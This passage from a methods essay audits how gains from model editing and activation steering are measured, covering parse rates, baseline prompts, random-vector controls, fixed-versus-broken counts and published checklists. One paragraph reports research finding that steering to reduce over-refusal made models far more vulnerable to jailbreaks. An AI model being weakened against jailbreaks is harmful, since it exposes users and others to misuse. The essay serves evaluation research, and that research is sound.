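Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a reply by several of the *Mirage* researchers, that fine-tuning, long used as a weak comparison in editing papers, had also looked worse than it should. The editing papers' code trained on one fact until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next without returning, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times. Switching to that order raised FT-M's reliability on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.3% to 99.7% after 1,000 zsRE edits, and that of another fine-tuning method, AdaLoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5%.

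They also chose which layer to train, processed the facts in small batches, and called the result LocFT-BF. The table gives percentages for the same model after 3,000 zsRE edits, all measured under free generation.

| Method | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 |
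| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 |

After 100,000 edits to the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, LocFT-BF still scored 99.8% on the original questions and 57.6% on rephrased ones, while general ability fell by only about two points. Editing can therefore succeed under realistic scoring. LocFT-BF has the advantage of training on all the facts together and being able to revisit them. Adding one fact immediately would require training on the accumulated set again, which its designers consider practical because it takes little compute.

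LocFT-BF's weakest results are on CounterFact, where many of the alternative prompts put irrelevant text before the original one. Generalisation was 33.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. But *KLOD* (2026) reports 53.0% for LocFT-BF on the same Llama model after the same number of CounterFact edits, also under free generation. *KLOD* scored 500 cases by exact match, while the original paper used a judge. Using free generation evidently isn't enough to make scores from different papers comparable.

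In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) make edits one at a time. Their method, GLIME, mixes each new fact with a few earlier ones and with general examples of good and bad responses. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLIME scored 83.0% on the edited prompts and 80.0% on rephrased ones under free generation, compared with 60.4% and 51.4% for AlphaEdit. It correctly answered only 18.4% of questions that required combining an edited fact with others.

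Jung and colleagues blame teacher forcing for the gap between teacher-forced and free-generation scores, but it can't explain their most extreme case. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 98.6% with teacher forcing and 20.1% with free generation. Teacher-forced scoring gives partial credit, so a wrong answer of n tokens loses at least 1/n of its credit. The wrong answers would need to be about 57 tokens long for 79.9% of answers to be wrong with an average loss of only 1.4%, and answers in these tests are usually a few words. The free-generation test must therefore differ in some other way, such as its prompt, stopping rule or text matching. AlphaEdit did better on the rephrased prompts (38.9%), which may be because they were questions, while the original prompts were unfinished sentences.

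Some recent papers have dropped teacher forcing but still use the correct answer's length. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate freely, stops it after as many tokens as the correct answer has, and gives partial credit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets the length to that of the longer of the new and old answers. *KLOD* uses teacher forcing for its main scores, though its free-generation check supports the same conclusions. By contrast, *EtCon* (2025) uses the realistic evaluation, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

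### "Is" and "is not"

Even a correct answer under free generation may come from a simple association between two names. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negation in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. In one example, they edited a model to change the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English". They also tried the reverse, inserting the statement that her language is *not* English and asking what it is.

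The tests covered nine methods related to ROME, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edit's target word after editing with MEMIT.

| Test set | Edited "is", asked "is" | Edited "is", asked "is not" | Edited "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
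| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

A model that had learned the facts should score low in the last two columns. ROME's design may explain why scores there are often not low. The edit acts at the subject's last token, and because the model processes text from left to right, its computation at that token can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer therefore outputs the same new value in both cases, and only later layers can take the negation into account.

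Liu and colleagues say that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. That doesn't fit Wiki-CounterFact, where the nine methods gave the target word after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time. Their main results also leave out the unedited model. If it tends to complete "is not" with "French", some of the failure comes from a general weakness with negation that the model had before editing.

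In a second test, the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer in 93.4% of Multi-CounterFact cases but judged the statement true in only 37.3%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, possibly because the model still stores the original fact. But the correct answer was always "true", so a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the score. Adding statements with the old answer, which the model should now judge false, would distinguish these explanations.

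Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose from options that included both the old answer and the new one. The unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After RLEdit, it chose the new answer 41.9% of the time but wrote it 72.5% of the time when asked an open-ended question. UltraEdit shows a similar gap, with the new answer chosen 37.3% of the time and written 58.5% of the time. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance", but the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer about as often as it wrote it (79.4% and 78.0%).

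## Tests that separate changed behaviour from repaired format

No single control would have caught every error in the cases so far. Free generation exposes a failed edit but not a label bias, and a better parser can't help a baseline model that was never told the task. An audit therefore needs several tests. They differ greatly in how much work they take, so it makes sense to start with those that need only the saved outputs.

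The test case is the invented model that scored 12% on 500 four-option questions. The parser could read only 100 of its answers, and 60 of those were right. Suppose a paper reports that a steering vector raised the model's accuracy to 66%, a gain of 54 points.

### Checks on the saved outputs

An auditor should first count how many outputs the parser could read and how often each answer occurs, both with and without the vector. In the example, the parse rate rises from 20% to 100%, so the baseline is unusable as it stands. The answer counts reveal a model that gives every input the same label, and can also expose faulty scoring code. Yuan and Vlachos report that their script first gave Llama a macro F1 of 0.82. Macro F1 averages one score per label, but the script left out the contradiction label, which should have counted as zero because Llama had recognised no contradictions. The corrected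 figure was 0.41.

Both counts can look normal when something is wrong. A parser may extract "A" from "A common mistake is to...", and the letters may be evenly spread even though many answers have switched from one letter to another. Reading about 30 outputs from each condition, including ones the parser could read, takes less than an hour and catches many of these problems.

Comparing the baseline with chance, the majority-class score and published scores takes only minutes. The majority-class score matters because it changes with the mix of questions. Llama answered "entailment" almost every time on one of Yuan and Vlachos's sets and on a larger one, but it scored 69.6% on the first and 52.6% on the second because the share of entailments differed.

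A baseline can be well above chance and still far too low, as LLaMA-65B's 48.8% on MMLU was. Published scores help catch such cases, but they may come from a different prompt or harness. If the baseline doesn't match the published score, that is a reason to investigate it. Subtracting the difference from the gain corrects the gain only roughly.

### Repairing the baseline

The next step is to rerun the unsteered model with its own chat template, a clear request for the answer format and several wordings of the prompt. This detects gains that a sentence in the prompt could have produced. It requires one run per prompt, on questions set aside for this test. The best prompt for the unsteered model may not suit the steered one, so the auditor should run the old and new prompts with and without the steering vector.

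Both conditions also need the same extraction rule. For example, *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the When2Tool benchmark to compare steering with *prefilling*, which starts the model's reply with a fixed sentence. The benchmark's strict scoring could fall back on requiring the whole reply to match the reference answer, which penalised the explanations that prefilling encouraged. Applying a new parser to saved outputs takes little effort, but someone should check by hand the answers on which the old and new parsers disagree.

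Ke and colleagues' replacement parser removes the added sentence and looks for a boxed answer, the words "answer is", the last line or a final value. It re-marked 68 baseline answers from wrong to right. They inspected all 68, found that each was a correct answer in a different format, and excluded the strict scores from all their claims. They don't describe inspecting the steered or prefilled replies in the same way. A lenient parser is more likely to credit a lucky match when a reply is long, so an auditor should sample disagreements between the strict and lenient parsers from every condition.

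If some outputs contain no answer a parser could find, constrained re-extraction with the steering vector switched off can supply one. This takes a short extra pass per output, and the letter the model is forced to choose may differ from what it would have written.

In the example, these repairs make every answer readable, and the unsteered model gets 305 of the 500 questions right (61%). The steered model still gets 330 right (66%) under the same prompt and parser. The baseline's format therefore accounts for 49 of the reported 54 points, leaving 5 unexplained.

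### Simpler changes that might do the same

An auditor can test whether the remaining gain is a label bias by adding a constant to one label's logit on every question. With four options, the auditor can use other questions to tune a separate constant for each letter. If the software saved the letters' logits, this requires no new model runs.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It studies how a model chooses between calling a tool, asking for missing information, answering directly and declining. The software adds a steering vector only when a classifier predicts that the model is about to make a particular mistake. On Qwen3-8B, steering corrected 38 decisions of the targeted kind, and directly shifting the scores of the possible actions corrected 37. Steering changed fewer of the other decisions to a new wrong action (14 against 21), but that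 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.189). As with contrastive decoding, similar totals can come from different answers, so the methods should be compared question by question.

Random vectors of the same length test whether any disturbance of that size would help. With m random vectors, of which k do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(m + 1)

Li and Li used 59 in their main tests, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/60, or 0.017. The results from their earlier tests show why the control matters:

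| Model | Net decisions corrected by the real vector | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | average +25, best +50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | positive | 5 of 20 did at least as well |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | average +29 |

Mistral's gain would look like a modest success without the last column. For Llama, the formula gives p = 0.29.

Testing several random vectors takes the most compute of these tests, since each vector needs its own run, but the result from a single random vector can be misleading. Ke and colleagues built five control vectors from randomly chosen neurons in the same layers and applied them to Qwen3-4B. The rate of unnecessary tool calls averaged 16.7% across the five, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. These controls also contained some information about the task, because they were built from the same correct and failed examples as the real vector.

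If a steering vector outperforms fully random vectors, that rules out a general disturbance as the explanation but not a label bias, because random vectors almost never point towards a label. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B. In Yuan and Vlachos's audit, random vectors changed no outputs, although the audited vector did little more than switch the label.

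### Other tasks and other formats

The cross-rule transfer test applies the steering vector to related tasks that the model already does well. It needs only a few hundred extra items, though suitable ones may be hard to find.

Yuan and Vlachos's protocol classifies an intervention as a "generalized reasoning circuit repair" if accuracy on these tasks stays at 95% or higher. This criterion is too generous because a constant bias can correct every contradiction without breaking a single entailment, as the calculation with logit gaps of 2 and 6 showed. A weak bias will also leave an answer unchanged if the model favours it by a wide margin. The test should therefore include some questions that the unsteered model gets right by a narrow margin.

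Repeating the comparison with a second answer format tests whether the gain depends on particular labels. For the 500 questions, the auditor could remove the letters and have a judge mark written answers, which would require one more run per condition plus the judging. Yuan and Vlachos replaced their labels with "Yes" and "No" and then with "A" and "B", and Llama still recognised none of the contradictions. This is good evidence that the original failure didn't depend on the words "entailment" and "contradiction". However, they don't report steered accuracy with the new labels, so we can't tell whether the gain from steering depends on the original ones.

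The new format can cause its own format failures, so its parse rates need checking too. If the gain disappears, the vector may still have changed how the model picks letters, but the result doesn't support a claim about the model's answers in general.

### Fixed and broken answers

The last step is to count how many answers the vector fixed and how many it broke, using the repaired prompt and parser. This requires no further model runs once both conditions have answered the same questions. In the example, the vector fixed 55 answers and broke 30, a net gain of 25 answers, or 5 points.

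McNemar's test uses only these 85 changed answers. If the vector had no overall effect, a fixed answer would be as likely as a broken one, so the test measures how often 85 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 55 to 30. With f fixed and b broken, an approximate version is

χ² = (|f − b| − 1)²/(f + b) = 24²/85 = 6.8

which gives p = 0.009. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.4 to 8.6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give p = 0.10, because that ignores how many answers stayed the same.

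The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence:

| Fixed | Broken | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 0.00000006 |
| 55 | 30 | 25 | 0.009 |
| 150 | 125 | 25 | 0.15 |

McNemar's test can't detect format failures. On the original scores, with a net gain of 270 answers, it would give a very small p-value, because an answer that became readable counts as fixed. It also can't detect changes that cancel out. When Yuan and Vlachos steered Llama on CLUTRR, they fixed 50 answers and broke 50, so the test would show no effect even though every answer had changed.

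Steering can also produce a significant net gain while breaking many correct decisions. In Li and Li's test of Phi-3.5-mini, steering fixed 107 decisions and broke 52, which would give a p-value of about 0.00002. But the classifier had applied the vector to only 93 decisions that were already right, so steering broke more than half of those. It also changed 46 decisions from one wrong action to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

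The p-value of 0.009 is valid only if the researchers chose the vector without looking at these 500 questions. If they had tried 20 combinations of layer and strength on these questions and kept the best, a simple correction (multiplying by 20) would raise the p-value to 0.18.

If the researchers chose the vector using questions outside this test, they can claim that it raised accuracy on the test by about 5 points, fixing 55 answers and breaking 30. They should add that the other 49 points of the reported gain came from making the baseline's answers readable, which a better prompt and parser did without the vector.

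### Four kinds of claim

The researchers will probably want to say more than that, and the evidence they need depends on what they say.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Usefulness: people get more right answers | The best prompt without the vector, answers fixed and broken, and effects on other tasks |
| Elicitation: the vector brings out an ability the model had | A readable baseline, a constant logit bias, random vectors, a second format, and signs that the unsteered model can sometimes succeed |
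| Knowledge: the model has information it lacked before | The tests for elicitation, repeated failure by the unsteered model under many prompts and samples, and success on rephrased questions and on inferences from the new facts |
| Mechanism: for example, the model reasons better | A constant logit bias, tasks it already does well, and experiments on the reasoning itself |

In the example, it is implausible that steering added knowledge. The software adds the same vector on every question, so a vector built from other questions can't contain the 55 new answers. Those answers must come from the model itself or from luck.

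The gain could plausibly come from elicitation, but it could also come from a bias towards one letter that the model had used too rarely. Counting which letters the changed answers moved to would help tell these apart, and it requires no new runs. If 50 of the 55 answers that became correct and 28 of the 30 that became wrong had moved to B, adding a constant to B's score would probably produce a similar gain.

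A claim about mechanism needs more evidence than passed tests on answers. Yuan and Vlachos's timing experiment provides some, since steering the reasoning alone recovered no contradictions. If the vector had improved answers only when it acted during the reasoning, and the reasoning had also become more accurate, that would support the claim that the vector improves the reasoning.

### Is a usable format a real gain?

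Someone could object that the other 49 points are a real benefit. A company that feeds the model's answers into a database now gets 330 right answers instead of 60, and may not care why. Romanou and colleagues made a similar argument for scoring generated text.

This is correct as a claim about usefulness, but it needs a comparison with simpler ways to get the same benefit. The better prompt and parser already produce 305 right answers, so the vector adds 25. If the company can't change its prompt or parser, the full 270 is the relevant figure, though it still doesn't measure what the model knows.

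The objection is strongest when the output contains no answer to parse, as with the repetitive loops that Wang and colleagues' training stopped. In such cases, a fair comparison would include other ways to stop the repetition.

Yuan and Vlachos object only to treating such gains as "cognitive repair", so they may still agree that the readable output has value. Reporting the content and format margins separately lets each reader use the figure that matters to them.

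### Is a tuned baseline unfair?

Testing many prompts and keeping the best can favour the baseline. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 61%. On 500 questions the standard error is 2.2 points, so if the scores varied independently, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. That would hide most of the example's 5-point gain. Scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so this error would be smaller in practice.

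Researchers can fix this by choosing the prompt on separate questions and testing it once, under the same rules as the vector. They don't need to give up a good baseline prompt. The search usually favours steering anyway, because few researchers try as many prompts as Da Silva and colleagues tried steering settings.

Ke and colleagues' main experiment is better controlled than most, but it still gives steering more attention than the prompt. They chose the strengths and the detector's thresholds on validation data and kept them fixed for the test. The settings they list allow 24 combinations. For the prompt, they compared three styles on Qwen3-4B:

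| Prompt style | Unnecessary calls (%) | Missed calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 2.8 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 17.3 |
| Directive | 26.0 | 13.8 |

They conclude that no prompt style avoids the trade-off between the two errors. But the neutral prompt, which they used for the main results, did worse than the directive prompt on both errors. The difference is too small to explain why steering reduced this model's unnecessary calls from 27.1% to 3.4%.

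The random control on the same model is more troubling, because unnecessary calls still fell to 5.6% when the detector chose the prompts but the software added a random vector. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on the direction the researchers had found. The real vector was better at restoring necessary calls, with 91.1% correct against 80.0% for the random vector and 75.6% without steering. But this test used only 45 prompts, so the gain over no steering is 7 prompts, and the control used only one random vector.

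The first test on the list is also worth running on one of their baselines. Without steering, Gemma-3-4B made the required tool call on only 7.8% of prompts, although Ke and colleagues had chosen prompts for which the model had already shown that it could make the call. Steering raised the rate to 50.8%. A call counts only if the parser can read it, so some of the gain may be repaired format. In a separate test, a random vector applied to every prompt raised the rate to 25.5%, which also suggests that the baseline was fragile. Parse rates before and after steering would help show how much of the gain came from repaired format.

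### Published checklists

Yuan and Vlachos end their audit with a checklist for steering:

1. Test the vector on related tasks the model already does well.
2. Report side effects both when steering only the failing tasks and when steering everything.
3. Plot the labels before and after steering.
4. Compare the vector with a constant logit bias.
5. For open models, measure how closely the vector lines up with the output weights for the labels.

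This list is good for detecting label bias, but it doesn't call for testing with a better prompt, a shared extraction rule or a second answer format. It doesn't require random vectors either, although Yuan and Vlachos tried some. It also omits parse rate, which is the first thing to check in their DeepSeek result. The plot of labels would reveal parse failures only if it had a bar for unreadable answers.

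Li and Li's criteria are stricter about what counts as a correction. The new decision must be the right one, decisions that were already right must mostly survive, and the confidence intervals must meet limits set before the test. Li and Li apply these criteria through ten conditions. One is that at least half of the decisions that leave the targeted error must reach the right action, and the lower end of the confidence interval must also exceed half. Qwen3-4B reached 58% and Gemma-2-9B 63%, but their intervals extended below 50%, so Li and Li did not call either result a repair.

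Only Qwen3-8B passed, and its result shows two gaps in the criteria. Directly shifting the action scores worked almost as well as steering, so passing doesn't rule out a simple bias. And although steering broke none of the 211 decisions that were already right, the classifier applied the vector to only six of them. With so few cases, the true damage rate could be as high as 39%. Li and Li acknowledge this limit, but their rule uses the rate among all 211.

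The criteria also don't cover answer format. Li and Li's main tests score the four possible actions directly, so no answer can be unreadable. They planned to use generated text on another benchmark, but dropped that benchmark before steering because it failed their entry requirements.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, focus on what an intervention changes besides its target. They distinguish general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, behaviour closely related to the target, and how well that related behaviour holds up under unusual or hostile prompts. When steering is meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless questions, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, and the hostile prompts are jailbreaks, which are designed to get around refusals. This steering mostly preserved refusals of ordinary harmful requests but made the models much more vulnerable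 to jailbreaks.

Of 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight had checked some general ability, two had at least partly checked related behaviour, and none had checked it under hostile prompts. Their framework would catch harm that most of the tests above miss, but it doesn't test whether the main gain is a repaired format. It measures side effects as the steered score minus the unsteered score, so a broken baseline can also hide damage. If the parser could read only a fifth of a model's MMLU answers before steering, steering could raise the model's score by making more answers readable, even if the answers themselves got worse.

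In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention comparing a model with and without an intervention. In a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers argue that accuracy is a necessary but insufficient objective, and urge NIST to give reliability more weight.

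A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, addresses uncertainty in benchmark scores with statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's accuracy. NIST tested them on 22 frontier models. This method can make comparisons more precise, but it uses answers that software has already scored. If the software marks an unreadable answer as wrong, the estimates will still include that mistake.

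An international network of government institutes, including those of the US, UK and EU, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly excludes how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still describe a repaired answer format as new knowledge.

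*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that benchmarks "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". It also recommends statistical comparisons and an analysis of errors. In studies of steering or editing, these recommendations need to be applied both before and after the intervention, because it can change how well a benchmark measures the model as well as how the model behaves.
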